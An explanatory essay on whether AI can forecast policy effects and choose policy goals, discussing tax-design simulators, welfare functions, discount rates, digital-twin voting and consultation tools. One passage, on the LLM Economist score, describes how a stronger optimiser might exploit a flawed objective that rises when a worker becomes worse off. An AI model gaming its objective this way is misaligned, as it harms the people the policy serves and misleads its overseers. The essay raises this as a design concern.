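It could easily upset the estimate for the invented tax. Suppose the country taxes company profits at 20 per cent. While income tax is also 20 per cent, nobody saves tax by setting up a company and calling their earnings profit. Once income tax rises to 25 per cent, the $120,000 household can save $5,000 a year in tax this way. If a company costs $3,000 a year to run, only the richest million households gain by having one. If they all do it, the government loses $5 billion of the expected $12.5 billion. No amount of data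 from earlier years would show this.

Language models may have an advantage here because they can read the new rule. A model trained on books about tax planning may predict that some people will form a company to reduce their tax, which a program that extends past trends cannot do. In *LLM Economist* (2025), simulated workers respond to each new set of tax rates, and the simulation has to recalculate the best rate as their responses shift. This allows for the Lucas critique, that past behavior can be a poor guide once policy changes, but somebody still has to check whether real workers would respond as the simulated ones do.

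Huang and colleagues' results suggest that data on ordinary behaviour are of limited help in predicting how households react to a policy. They trained a small language model on about 100,000 examples of what households normally do, and averaged 16 of its answers to each question. On new numerical questions of the same kind, its error fell from 14 per cent above that of a no-change forecast to 13 per cent below. On questions about reactions to a policy or shock, which the training had left out, its error fell from 43 per cent above to 13 per cent above, so assuming that nobody would react still gave better predictions.

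Human forecasters also struggle with events that have no close precedent. When energy prices jumped in 2022, the OBR predicted the direct effect on inflation fairly well but underestimated what followed, as workers in a tight labour market won higher wages. It has since changed its models, and the next energy shock will show how well the new assumptions work. A government introducing an unprecedented policy can start with a trial or in one region, and compare the results with the forecast before going further. AI systems that search for the best tax policy need this check even more because their success depends on an accurate simulator, as Rawat (2026) points out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*.

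### Which effects count, and for how long

Even a perfect forecaster would have to decide which effects to include. If the hypothetical tax leads a parent to work fewer hours, the family loses income but the parent gains time with the children. A revenue estimate includes only the lost tax revenue.

The result also depends on how many years an estimate covers. Suppose a cure costs the government $500,000 now and saves it $40,000 a year in treatment. The cure has a net cost of $100,000 over ten years but a net saving of $300,000 over 20. Estimates for Congress normally cover ten years. In written answers to questions from a congressional hearing, CBO (2026) said it was building its capacity to analyse long-lasting and curative treatments over various periods. It has already looked beyond ten years for anti-obesity drugs and cigarette taxes.

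Estimates over long periods also need a discount rate, which reduces the value of future benefits. At a rate *r*, a benefit *B* that arrives in *t* years is worth this much today:

*B* / (1 + *r*)*ᵗ*

A benefit of 100 in 50 years is worth about 37 today at a discount rate of 2 per cent, 23 at 3 per cent and 3 at 7 per cent. Even if engineers agree completely about a future flood, a wall that costs 30 now and prevents damage of 100 in 50 years is worth building at 2 per cent but not at 3 per cent.

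One common way to set the rate uses a formula that goes back to the mathematician Frank Ramsey:

*r* = *δ* + *ηg*

Here *g* is the expected growth in income per person, *η* reflects how much less an extra dollar is worth to someone richer, and *δ* is how much less people's welfare counts merely because they live later. If *g* is 2 per cent, *η* is 1 and *δ* is 0, the rate is 2 per cent. Raising *δ* to 1 per cent raises the rate to 3 per cent, and the flood wall would not be built.

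Better AI could improve growth forecasts, but it can't determine from economic data how much future people should count. Some economists avoid this ethical question by taking the discount rate from financial markets. That makes the rate easier to agree on, but market rates reflect the choices of people who save and borrow today, and the people who will live behind the wall in 50 years have little part in those choices. If an official asks a model whether the wall is worth building and doesn't specify a rate, the rate becomes another assumption the model makes without saying so.

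### How sure a forecaster needs to be

Deciding how to use an uncertain forecast also involves values. Vivalt ranked the possible effects by the average forecast, then by an optimistic forecast that the result had a 10 per cent chance of exceeding. Switching between the rankings changed 21 to 40 per cent of the top tenth, depending on the model. A government that can easily abandon failures might prefer the optimistic ranking, but one that can't reverse the policy probably shouldn't.

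The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists can't avoid value judgements even when they only report facts. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, people rightly demand stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

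Suppose a model gives an 85 per cent probability that a cut in housing benefit will not increase homelessness. One minister thinks that wrongly accepting this claim would be four times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, and another thinks it would be nine times as bad. If wrongly accepting a claim is *k* times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, it makes sense to accept it only when its probability is above *k*/(*k* + 1). That threshold is 80 per cent for the first minister and 90 per cent for the second, so only the first should accept the claim, even though they agree about the evidence.

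Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, replied in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses and can instead report the 85 per cent and leave the ministers to decide what to do. Rudner had anticipated this and argued that saying the probability is 85 per cent is itself accepting a hypothesis. Jeffrey's supporters can answer that being 85 per cent confident of something is different from accepting a claim about one's own confidence.

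AI makes Jeffrey's approach more practical, because analysts can easily run a simulation under thousands of assumptions and publish the whole range of results. They still have to decide which assumptions are too unlikely to include, and Rudner's argument applies to each of those decisions. But the ministers could at least see more of the uncertainty than they would from a single figure.

Budget rules often require a single figure. Congress generally uses one set of CBO projections to enforce its rules, so a bill is either within the limit or over it. Forecasters usually aim for the middle of the range of possible outcomes, which is sensible if overestimating is just as bad as underestimating.

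## Why a prediction does not choose a goal

In a real budget debate, people disagree about both forecasts and aims, so it is hard to tell how much of the disagreement better forecasts would settle. To separate the two, suppose a country has a poorer and a richer group of equal size, and the finance minister has to choose one of three plans. An AI system predicts, without error, each group's average income under each plan, in thousands of dollars.

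| Plan | Poorer group | Richer group | Total | Product | Lower income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 20 | 100 | 120 | 2,000 | 20 |
| Y | 30 | 80 | 110 | 2,400 | 30 |
| Z | 35 | 60 | 95 | 2,100 | 35 |

Plan X has the highest total, plan Y the highest product, and plan Z the highest income for the poorer group. The minister could not decide which column to use by running the forecast again, because all three come from the same forecast.

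### Three ways to rank the same plans

Each of the last three columns is a social welfare function, a formula that combines individual people's welfare into one score. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), a paper comparing game theory with reinforcement learning (software learning by trial and error), calls the sum utilitarian and the minimum egalitarian. If a society had only one member, both formulas would give the same ranking. With two or more, someone has to decide how to combine the members' welfare.

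Strictly, utilitarians add up well-being, not money. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's well-being, total well-being is the sum of the logarithms of the incomes. That sum ranks the plans in the same order as the product does, because log 30 + log 80 = log 2,400. A utilitarian who accepts that assumption about income would therefore choose Y over X. Surveys might show whether the assumption is true, but they can't show that a government should add up people's well-being.

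The minister could also keep the sum but give the poorer group extra weight. If a unit of income for that group counts *w* times as much as a unit for the richer group, plan X scores 20*w* + 100, Y scores 30*w* + 80 and Z scores 35*w* + 60. Y beats X when *w* is above 2, and Z beats Y when *w* is above 4.

Few ministers have a value of *w* in mind, but they can say how much they would take from the richer group to give the poorer group one more unit. Moving from X to Y takes 20 from the richer group and gives the poorer group 10, so the richer group loses two units for each unit the poorer group gains. Moving from Y to Z takes another 20 and gives only 5 more, so the richer group loses four units for each unit gained. An adviser can report these ratios, and which plan follows from each answer, without having a view on *w*.

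Better AI might also make the choice easier by finding new plans. Suppose it found one that gave the two groups 36 and 101. That plan would come first in all three columns, and the minister would no longer need to settle *w*. Many political disagreements may likewise exist mainly because people don't know what is possible. But a search eventually runs out of plans that help everyone. Even the new plan would not satisfy a minister who cared most about the gap between the groups, which would be 65, compared with 25 under Z.

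### From "is" to "ought"

The philosopher David Hume noticed in 1740 that writers on morality moved from describing how things are to saying how they ought to be, without explaining the step. The prediction that plan Z would raise the poorer group's income to 35 does not imply that the government should adopt plan Z without a further premise, such as that the government should put the poorest first.

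Philosophers still dispute whether facts alone can create obligations. John Searle argued in 1964 that some can, such as the fact that someone has made a promise. Similarly, Congress has told the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to pursue maximum employment and stable prices, so a forecast of high inflation gives its officials a reason to act. But the obligation comes from Congress's instruction, and officials use the forecast only to judge when that instruction applies.

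The Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen built this division of labour into economic planning in the early 1950s. In his scheme, politicians set targets, such as a level of employment. Economists then use a model of the economy to work out how to set instruments, such as tax rates, to reach those targets. In general, a government needs at least as many independent instruments as it has targets.

Suppose each dollar of a congestion charge cuts traffic by 2 per cent and raises $3 million a year. A city that wants 20 per cent less traffic should charge $10, which raises $30 million. If it also wants $50 million for buses, no single charge will meet both targets, so the city needs another source of revenue, such as a property levy that raises $20 million. A computer can calculate the charge and the levy, but it needs the 20 per cent and the $50 million as inputs.

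Targets and instruments are not always easy to separate. The Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal objected in the 1930s that people care about the means as well as the ends. For example, a city could cut traffic by banning half of all cars on alternate days instead of charging drivers. Residents might think the ban fairer than the charge, or much worse, even if both cleared the roads equally well. Economists can add such concerns to the objective, but only after someone has raised them.

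Roger Pielke, a political scientist, drew a related distinction between kinds of adviser in *The Honest Broker* (2007). An issue advocate narrows the choice, usually to one option, while an honest broker widens it or makes it clearer. Pielke considers both roles legitimate but objects when advisers present advocacy as if it were only science. An adviser who tells the minister that Y is "optimal" without mentioning the product formula does this, perhaps unintentionally. One who reports the thresholds of 2 and 4 comes much closer to being an honest broker, but has still chosen to divide the country into two groups and to count only income.

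### How the AI Economist found its taxes

The AI Economist is a well-known attempt to have AI design a tax system. The fullest account, by Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), describes a small simulated economy on a grid. Four or ten AI agents gather wood and stone, trade them for coins and build houses. The most skilled builders can earn three times as much from a house as the least skilled. Each agent tries to maximise its own well-being, which rises with its coins and falls with the work it does.

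A run lasts ten tax years. At the start of each year another AI system, the planner, sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets. At the end of the year the simulation shares the revenue equally among the agents. The agents learn what pays best under the current taxes, while the planner learns which taxes lead to the best result once the agents have adjusted.

This two-level training is unstable because each side keeps changing the problem the other is trying to solve. The researchers therefore trained the agents for 50 million steps without taxes, then introduced taxes gradually over a second phase of a billion steps. They kept the rates close to random at first, so that the agents learned to respond to many tax systems before the planner began to favour some of them.

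The main comparison was with a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. At each income level, it sets the tax rate on an extra dollar at

(1 − *G*) / (1 − *G* + *ae*)

Here *a* depends on how incomes are distributed, and *e* measures how strongly people's incomes respond to tax. Both are matters of fact. *G* is how much an extra dollar counts when it goes to people above that income level, compared with an average person. Economists can improve their estimate of *e* without learning anything about *G*, but the rate depends on both. If *ae* is 0.5, raising *G* from 0 to 0.5 lowers the rate from 67 to 50 per cent.

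In a very simple economy where the assumptions of Saez's formula hold, the AI planner found nearly the same taxes as the formula. In the grid economy with four agents, it beat the formula by 8 per cent on one measure of social welfare and 12 per cent on another. With ten agents, it beat the formula by 2 and 8.6 per cent on the same measures.

The advantage came from better prediction. Saez's formula assumes that one person's response to tax doesn't affect anybody else, but in the simulation a high tax on the best builder led it to buy less wood and stone, which lowered the incomes of the agents who gathered them. Agents also learned to shift income between years to pay less tax, but the planner's taxes still performed well.

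The researchers write that the results are not ready for use as real policy. The simulated economy is tiny, and they could give no intuitive explanation of the tax schedules. In one setting, the planner taxed middle incomes most and the brackets on either side least. A finance minister who adopted such a schedule would need to give middle-income taxpayers a better reason than its top score in the simulation.

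Zheng and colleagues chose both measures of welfare themselves. One adds up the agents' well-being, weighting each agent in inverse proportion to income, so an agent with 20 coins counts five times as much as one with 100. They call this utilitarian, although a plain utilitarian sum would weight everyone equally. The other multiplies equality by productivity, which is the total number of coins.

The second measure sounds like an even balance between two aims. For two people it is nothing of the kind. If the poorer has *p* coins and the richer has *r*, the researchers' equality score works out as

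1 − (*r* − *p*) / (*r* + *p*) = 2*p* / (*r* + *p*)

Multiplying by the total, *r* + *p*, leaves 2*p*. The score is twice the lower income, so it would rank the minister's three plans in the same order as the egalitarian formula, with Z first.

With more agents, the same algebra gives each one a weight that depends on their rank from poorest to richest. In the four-agent economy, a coin counts for 2 if the poorest agent has it, 1.33 if the second poorest does, 0.67 if the third poorest does, and 0 if the richest does. However many agents there are, the richest agent's coins add to the score only if taxes pass them on to someone else.

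This makes the measure a borderline case of the generalized Gini welfare functions, a family of formulas that weight people by their rank. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses versions in which every weight is positive, so a gain for anyone raises the score. A researcher who gave the richest agent a weight of 0.2 could defend that choice equally well and might get different taxes.

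The choice of measure changed the results even for existing tax systems in the same simulated economy. Saez's formula always scored higher than a version of the US federal income tax on the weighted sum of well-being, but the US system often scored higher on equality times productivity, especially with ten agents.

With human players, whether the AI's taxes beat Saez's also depended on the measure. In the first version of *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020), people recruited online earned real money playing a version of the game. The AI's taxes did about as well as Saez's on equality and productivity, and better on the weighted sum.

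The percentage gain can also depend on the measure. Well-being has no natural zero, so adding 100 to everyone's score would change no ranking. But it would turn an 8 per cent rise, from 100 to 108, into a 4 per cent rise, from 200 to 208. The 12 per cent gain is easier to interpret because it is based on coins, which have a natural zero.

### Who chose the objective in later systems

Later researchers changed the planner, the economy or both. *Large Legislative Models* (Gasztowtt, Smith and colleagues, 2024) replaced the specially trained planner with ordinary language models. *TaxAgent* and *LLM Economist* used language models for both the government and the households. Rawat describes several other systems, including JUSTICE, which searches for climate policies, and a set of programs that learned to set US interest rates.

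| System | What the AI controls | How researchers score the result | Who chose the objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Economist | Tax rates in seven brackets | Weighted well-being, or equality times productivity | The researchers |
| Large Legislative Models | Taxes and rewards in three simple games | Usually the players' total reward | The researchers |
| TaxAgent | Tax rates for 50 households | Equality times productivity | The researchers, though the prompt left it to the model |
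| LLM Economist | Tax rates for up to 100 workers | Each worker's well-being divided by pre-tax income, then added up | The researchers; in one version, simulated workers elect the planner |
| JUSTICE | Climate policy in 57 regions | Global temperature and economic output | The researchers chose the two aims and tried 100 weightings |
| Interest-rate programs | The central bank's rate | Distance from 2 per cent inflation and 4.5 per cent unemployment | Congress set the broad aims, the Federal Reserve the 2 per cent, and the researchers the formula |

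Language models made the search much faster. In a game where seven players harvest apples that grow back only if enough remain, GPT-4o mini settled on a tax after about 36,000 steps, compared with 984,000 for the AI Economist, and did slightly better. The AI Economist did better in another game, because the language models tended not to offer large rewards for cleaning a river, even though apples would not grow beside it when it was dirty. Both language models did worse when Gasztowtt and colleagues asked them to maximise a number without telling them what it was for. Being told the goal let them use what they had learned in training, but somebody had to supply that goal. The researchers call their own definition of social welfare naive and expect a realistic one to have many parts.

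*TaxAgent* came closest to leaving the goal to the AI. Its prompt told the model to set the taxes "that you consider best for society" and let it choose any rates. But the prompt also supplied recent figures for productivity and equality and for no other social aim, which was a strong hint about which aims to pursue. The researchers then judged the result by their own formula.

The voting version of *LLM Economist* gave the choice to the simulated public. In a society of three workers, two kept electing each other as planner, and the third ended up about 25 per cent worse off. Voting doesn't settle how to treat the minority. Kenneth Arrow also proved in 1951 that no method of combining people's rankings meets all of a short list of reasonable conditions.

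JUSTICE is the most useful model for an adviser who wants to offer more options. Its researchers trained one policy for each of 100 weightings of temperature against output, then kept every policy that no other policy beat on both. Politicians could then see how a tenth of a degree trades off against output before choosing a policy.

A menu made this way can still omit reasonable compromises. Suppose that in the invented budget, plan Y gave the two groups 25 and 85. It would beat X only if *w* were above 3, and beat Z only if *w* were below 2.5, so no weighting would put it first. An adviser who tried every possible *w* would therefore never show Y to the minister, even though it would have the highest product of the three plans.

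Some disagreements are also about facts, and better AI could resolve those. In the AI Economist's simulation, having no taxes always led to the highest productivity, while in TaxAgent's it led to the lowest. At most one of these results can be right about a given country, and evidence could show which.

### When a model picks its own goal

A government could ask a model to choose the objective as well as the policy. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested what 20 language models do when given that choice. Each model assigned question-answering and maths tasks to 12 smaller models of varying ability. Giving most of the work to the most capable recipients produced more correct answers for the resources used, while spreading the work more widely was more equal. After every task, the model received feedback on both efficiency and equality.

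Most of the models Shi and colleagues tested favoured output and accepted considerable inequality. In Chupilkin's experiment with invented economic policies, models penalised inequality far more than they rewarded growth. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but the results give little reason to think that AI has a settled view a government could adopt. Shi and colleagues also made their models more egalitarian by putting threats or temptations in the prompt.

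The researchers ranked the models by multiplying fairness by efficiency, which put a version of DeepSeek-V3 first. Tencent's Hunyuan-TurboS would have won on efficiency alone, and Moonshot's Kimi K2 on fairness alone. Handing out the tasks at random scored higher than 15 of the 20 models. Those models' low scores may only mean that their allocations served a different goal from the one the researchers had in mind.

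Models also divide real budgets differently. When Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán asked four models to allocate Spain's social budget, GPT-4o gave pensions an average of 7.9 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4 gave them 25.6 per cent, a difference of about $69 billion on the $390 billion in the prompt. DeepSeek's allocations varied between runs, with health getting as little as 7 per cent in one and as much as 24 per cent in another. All the models had received the same description of Spain, so better information about the country would not necessarily have made their allocations more similar.

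These models are old by now, and newer ones might give more similar answers. The choice of model would then matter less, but the shared answer wouldn't necessarily be right. Even if every model allocated 15 per cent to pensions, that share would still need to be justified to pensioners.

### Why goals are hard to write down

If people have to supply the objective, they have to state it well enough for an optimiser to use, and they often leave things out. TaxAgent's taxes led to the best long-run score for equality multiplied by productivity, but the score did not include inflation, which ran at about 8 per cent in the simulated economy and was lower under Saez's formula. In the river game, an objective that counts only the total does not distinguish between the seven players taking turns at cleaning and one of them doing it all. Most people would object to the second arrangement but might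 not think to rule it out in advance.

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical relationships tend to break down when a government uses them for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. For example, officials who have to cut the number of words in a state's regulations can do so by deleting definitions that helped businesses comply.

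The score in *LLM Economist* has a flaw of this kind. It divides each worker's well-being by that worker's current pre-tax income, to give poorer workers more weight. A worker with a well-being of 100 and an income of 50 adds 2 to the score. If new taxes lead the worker to earn only 25, and government payments keep well-being at 80, the worker is worse off but adds 3.2. Pre-tax incomes stayed stable in the experiments, so the planner doesn't seem to have exploited this flaw, but a stronger optimiser might.

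Testing more plans can also make an imperfect simulation more misleading. Suppose an optimiser tests 10,000 tax plans, none of which would raise any extra money, and the simulation's errors have a standard deviation of $1 billion. The best-looking plan will typically appear to raise almost $4 billion, because the search picks the plan that the simulation overestimates most. Officials can catch this by testing that plan in a second simulation that makes different assumptions.

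Other problems appear only when people see the options. Suppose the minister's party promised to raise the poorer group's income to at least 32 and to keep the total at 100 or more. According to the forecast, only Z would keep the first promise, and only X and Y would keep the second. The party's voters never said which promise mattered more, because nobody had told them they would have to choose.

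Predictions can and should therefore change people's goals. A legislator who learns that a target would close half the country's small farms may decide to lower it. Frazier's proposal that legislators state their goals before they run a simulation would work better if they also expected to revise them afterwards.

In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield compare this problem to writing contracts. They argue that an AI system's objective will nearly always be incomplete, for the same reasons that contracts are. Nobody can foresee every situation, describing them all would take too much work, and some of what people want is hard to measure or prove.

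Contracts work anyway because people don't read them in isolation. If a firm pays a worker for each box carried across a room and someone leaves a vase in the way, the worker walks around it. The contract never mentions vases, but the worker knows the employer would object to a broken one, and a court would probably agree. A simple optimiser that earns points only for boxes gets none for avoiding the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems need some way to draw on the norms and laws that fill such gaps for people.

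Language models have made progress on this because they learned from a great deal of writing about what people expect of each other. A current model would probably warn a minister about the vase. But the comparison with contracts is weaker for a budget. The two sides of a contract have agreed to deal with each other, so a court can ask what they would have agreed about the vase. The poorer and richer groups in the invented country never agreed on a common purpose, and no norm determines whether *w* should be 3 or 5.

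In the economics of contracts, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that strong rewards can backfire when a job has several aims and the employer can measure only some of them. Teachers whose pay depends heavily on test scores may neglect whatever the tests leave out, so a school may do better with weaker incentives. Similarly, a government that doubts its formula could stop short of maximising it. Plan Y comes first or second in all three columns of the minister's table, which makes it a fairly safe choice for someone who can't decide between the columns. But it is still a choice, and a minister sure that the poorest should come first would have no reason to make it.

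### Two kinds of bottleneck

Setting goals can delay AI policy-making because a committee may take months to agree on what it wants, while an optimiser can compare thousands of budgets overnight. The work also grows with the number of groups affected, from one weight, *w*, for two groups to nine weights for ten.

Better AI could greatly ease this bottleneck. A system can work out which questions would change the answer and skip the rest. For example, the minister has to decide only whether *w* is above 2 and whether it is above 4, not its exact value. AI can also express weights as concrete trade-offs, look for conflicting promises, and search a proposed formula for loopholes before anyone relies on it. It could also draft several objectives for legislators to debate, which is easier than starting from nothing. Officials would have to check these drafts for missing aims, as they do for missing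 clauses.

Authority is a separate problem. A budget takes money from people who disagree with it, and they can ask what gives anyone the right to decide. Neither a correct forecast nor a correct opinion about *w*, if there is such a thing, would answer that question. The philosopher David Estlund argues that knowing best does not by itself entitle anyone to rule, even if everyone else would do well to listen. Similarly, a doctor who knows which operation a patient needs still has to get the patient's consent.

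Legislatures can delegate decisions. Congress lets the Federal Reserve set interest rates, and a parliament could pass a law letting an AI system choose any *w* between 2 and 4. The system would then have legal authority to choose 3. That authority would come from the parliament's vote, and a later parliament could take it back. An impressive forecasting record might persuade legislators to pass such a law, but would not by itself give the system any power over the budget.

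Progress on the first bottleneck could make it easier to overlook the second. If a model suggests a weight of 3 and a busy ministry leaves it in the spreadsheet, the weight becomes another unstated default. Someone could also hide a weight there deliberately. Zheng and colleagues warn that people might manipulate a future version of their system to increase inequality and hide the decision behind the AI's results. They recommend that any policy based on such a simulation use code that outsiders can inspect. Anyone who found *w* in the code could at least ask the minister to defend it.

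## Whether AI can learn a public's goals instead of being told them

A finance minister who can't decide how much extra weight to give the poorer group could ask the public. Few voters have a weight in mind, but they can say which budget they prefer. In the invented example, someone who judges budgets by the weighted total and prefers plan Y to both X and Z must have a *w* between 2 and 4. An AI system could find the weights that best fit many such choices, along with evidence from votes, surveys, behaviour and public discussion, so nobody would have to write the objective down.

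The strongest reply to the view that people must supply an optimiser's goals is that AI could learn those goals from the public. People have already set an algorithm's weights through public discussion, without AI. In the early 2000s, critics asked whether the US system for allocating donated kidneys was unfair to older patients and whether it gave enough weight to medical urgency. Consultations with the people affected led to a new formula with ten variables, which doctors and patient groups widely praised. The process took 20 years, according to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, an essay on AI in public debate. An AI system that could learn people's priorities in a few weeks would be very useful.

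### An agent for every citizen

The physicist César Hidalgo wants each citizen to have a software agent, or digital twin, that learns their views and takes part in political decisions for them. In a TED talk, Hidalgo pointed to low turnout, with a median of 67 per cent in presidential elections over the previous 30 years and 42 per cent in elections to the European Parliament. People who vote have to accept or reject a party's whole programme. According to Hidalgo's website, *Augmented Democracy*, twins would let people participate directly in many decisions. A voter's twin could support one party's pension policy and another's tax policy.

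Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, tested a simple version with data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election, during which 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices online between pairs of policies, drawn from 67 in the two main candidates' programmes. The researchers trained six language models on the choices and personal details of half the volunteers, then had the models predict the other half's choices. The best, Llama 2, was right 77 per cent of the time and three others about 70 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The models also tended to do better than a rule that assumes people always support their own side's proposals.

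The models received details such as each volunteer's age, education and political leaning, but none of the volunteer's own choices, so they were not yet personal twins. An agent given those choices might do better, and so might a newer model. But all six models predicted liberals' choices more accurately than those of conservatives and centrists, and graduates' choices more accurately than non-graduates'.

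The result of a vote can change if the twins are less accurate for one side than the other. Suppose 60 out of 100 citizens support a policy and 40 oppose it. If the twins are right for 75 per cent of each group, they cast 45 correct votes for the policy and 10 mistaken ones, so it passes with 55. If they are right for only 65 per cent of supporters but 80 per cent of opponents, they cast 39 correct votes for it and 8 mistaken ones, so it fails with 47.

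### An AI that learned to win votes

An AI system can also search directly for a policy that people will vote for. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, tried this at the AI company DeepMind with a four-player investment game. In each round, one player received 10 coins and the other three each received the same number, between 2 and 10. Each player decided how many coins to put into a common fund, which grew by 60 per cent. A rule then divided the fund among them.

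A good rule is hard to find. If everyone receives the same payout, a player who puts in one coin gets only 0.4 coins back, so people contribute less and less. If players instead receive 1.6 times what they put in, everyone gains by contributing, but the richest player stays far ahead. A third rule pays players according to the fraction of their coins that they contribute. If players with 10, 2, 2 and 2 coins all contribute everything, the fund grows from 16 coins to 25.6 and each player receives 6.4. The richest player then has fewer coins than they started with and little reason to contribute again.

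The researchers trained neural networks to imitate how earlier players had contributed and voted. A learning program then searched for the rule that won the most votes from these virtual players. The rule it found also rewarded players for the fraction of their coins they contributed, but it paid almost nothing to those who gave less than about half. New players tried this rule and a rival for ten rounds each, then voted.

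| Rival rule | Vote for the AI's rule |
|---|---|
| Same payout for everyone | 66.2% |
| 1.6 times each player's own contribution | 60.8% |
| Payout by fraction contributed | 54.5% |
| A rule the AI designed for purely self-interested players | 57.2% |
| People trained for an hour to share out the fund | 63.3% |

The AI's rule had no reliable lead over payout by fraction contributed in the most unequal groups, where it got 47.4 per cent. The rule designed for self-interested players shows why data on real people matter. It gave so much to the three poorer members that the richest stopped contributing, and everyone ended up with less.

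The AI learned which rule wins a majority, but the researchers decided that winning a majority was the goal. They also gave each player one vote, so the three poorer players had three-quarters of the votes. If three of the four voted for a rule, the group had a 75 per cent chance of playing the final rounds under it, so nobody could gain by voting against their real preference. The players, who were paid volunteers from Britain and the US, had tried both rules before they voted, and a country can't try out two tax systems that easily. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favour a majority at a minority's expense, and say that their results do not support "AI government".

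### A machine that drafts common ground

Koster's players could only choose between two rules, but a discussion can produce an option nobody had thought of. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) presents a mediator called the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It writes statements that people with different views might all endorse.

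Members of a small group first write down their opinions on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts group statements, for example 32 of them, and another predicts how each member would rank them. Software then counts the predicted rankings as votes and shows the group the top drafts. The members rank these and criticise the winner. The machine uses their criticism to write new versions, which they also rank. Each question took about 15 minutes.

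In a study of 5,734 people, Tessler and colleagues found that participants preferred the AI's statements to those written by human mediators and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups were also less divided after using the AI, but not after simply sharing opinions.

The researchers chose the questions and the counting method, but the participants supplied the opinions and ranked the statements. The machine's predicted votes only determined which drafts they saw. This is a fairly safe use of prediction, because a bad guess means the group misses a better draft but can't get a statement approved against the group's wishes. However, a statement that everyone endorses may still leave the hard choices open. People who agree that the tax system should be fair to poor families may have very different values of *w*.

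The counting method also affects whose views the statement reflects. After the round of criticism, the machine's statements gave minority views more weight than the minority's share of the group. The essay on AI mediation suggests that designers could deliberately choose a counting method that has this effect, but they would first have to decide how much extra weight a minority should get.

### AI voters and real city budgets

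In participatory budgeting, residents propose projects for part of a city's budget and vote on which ones to fund. In *Generative AI voting*, Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024) used AI models to simulate more than 50,000 voters, drawing on data from US national elections and a 2023 vote on city projects in Aarau, Switzerland. They gave the models each voter's background and politics and, for Aarau, the kinds of project the voter preferred. On a measure that compares the order of each pair of options, the AI's ballots matched people's 84.5 per cent of the time in the US elections, but less than 6 per cent of the time in the real Aarau vote, which had many more options.

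The AI matched the overall result in Aarau much better, though how well depended on the counting rule. Aarau used equal shares, which divides the budget equally among the voters and spends each voter's share only on projects they voted for. The match was about 70 per cent with this rule and a similar one, but much lower with the usual rule, which funds the most popular projects until the money runs out.

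A close match under equal shares is weaker evidence that the AI understood the voters than it first appears, because the rule funds many cheap projects that need little support. Even when 80 per cent of the voters abstained and no AI replaced them, the rule still funded 84 per cent of the original winners. Majumdar and colleagues also found that AI did more to restore the original result when it stood in for people likely to abstain than when it stood in for people picked at random. They could check this only because all those people had voted, and they don't recommend using AI to replace voters.

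These models are now old, as are those in *LLM Voting* (2024), which found that AI voters were less diverse than people and paid more attention to cost. Newer models may be more accurate, but a city that had stopped holding real votes would have no votes to check them against.

Zambrano, Contet and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Shortlisting in Participatory Budgeting*, tested AI on a narrower task, shortlisting the projects residents propose. Residents can propose far more projects than voters could read about. Cambridge, Massachusetts, received over 1,300 and took months to cut them to 20. The researchers used models to predict each project's vote count from the previous year's votes in Toulouse, Wrocław and Warsaw. In each city, the best method put roughly 70 to 78 per cent of pairs of projects in the right order. That was not accurate enough to produce a short list without losing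 winners. In Toulouse, where 72 of 183 projects won funding, a shortlist would have needed at least 140 projects to include all the winners.

Voters would still make the final choice from such a shortlist, but they could not vote for a project the AI had removed. Predictions based on old votes also favour projects that resemble past winners. Zambrano and colleagues point out that a project the city has already funded would score well again. They want people to review the ranking and consider other aims, such as diversity.

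AI can also help design the counting rule. *Large Language Models for Designing Participatory Budgeting Rules* (Thach, Sha and Chan, 2026) uses language models to search for rules that do well on both utility and fairness. The two aims conflict, so somebody still has to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

### Fifty thousand responses in two hours

In a public consultation, people can explain what they want in their own words. The British government built an AI tool called Consult to help officials deal with the answers. In 2025 it sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry into themes in about two hours, for £240, according to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*. Experts then spent 22 hours checking the results, which is less than two seconds per response, so they can only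 have checked a sample.

The government reports that Consult agreed with at least one of two groups of experts 83 per cent of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55 per cent of the time. This comparison favours Consult, which had two chances to agree. A fairer measure compares two sets of answers at a time, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Consult's lead is smaller on this measure. It scored 0.79 with one group and 0.82 with the other, while the two groups scored 0.74 with each other.

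A larger test used a consultation on disability benefits. The Incubator for AI, the government team that built Consult, reports in its *Consult Evaluation* (2025) that 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses. Officials had first approved the list of themes. In the main phase of the test, reviewers left Consult's choice of themes unchanged for 73 per cent of responses. Automation bias may have raised that share, because reviewers saw Consult's answer before giving their own and typically took 19 seconds per response. When they made changes, they added themes almost three times as often as they removed them, so Consult's usual mistake was to miss something a person had said.

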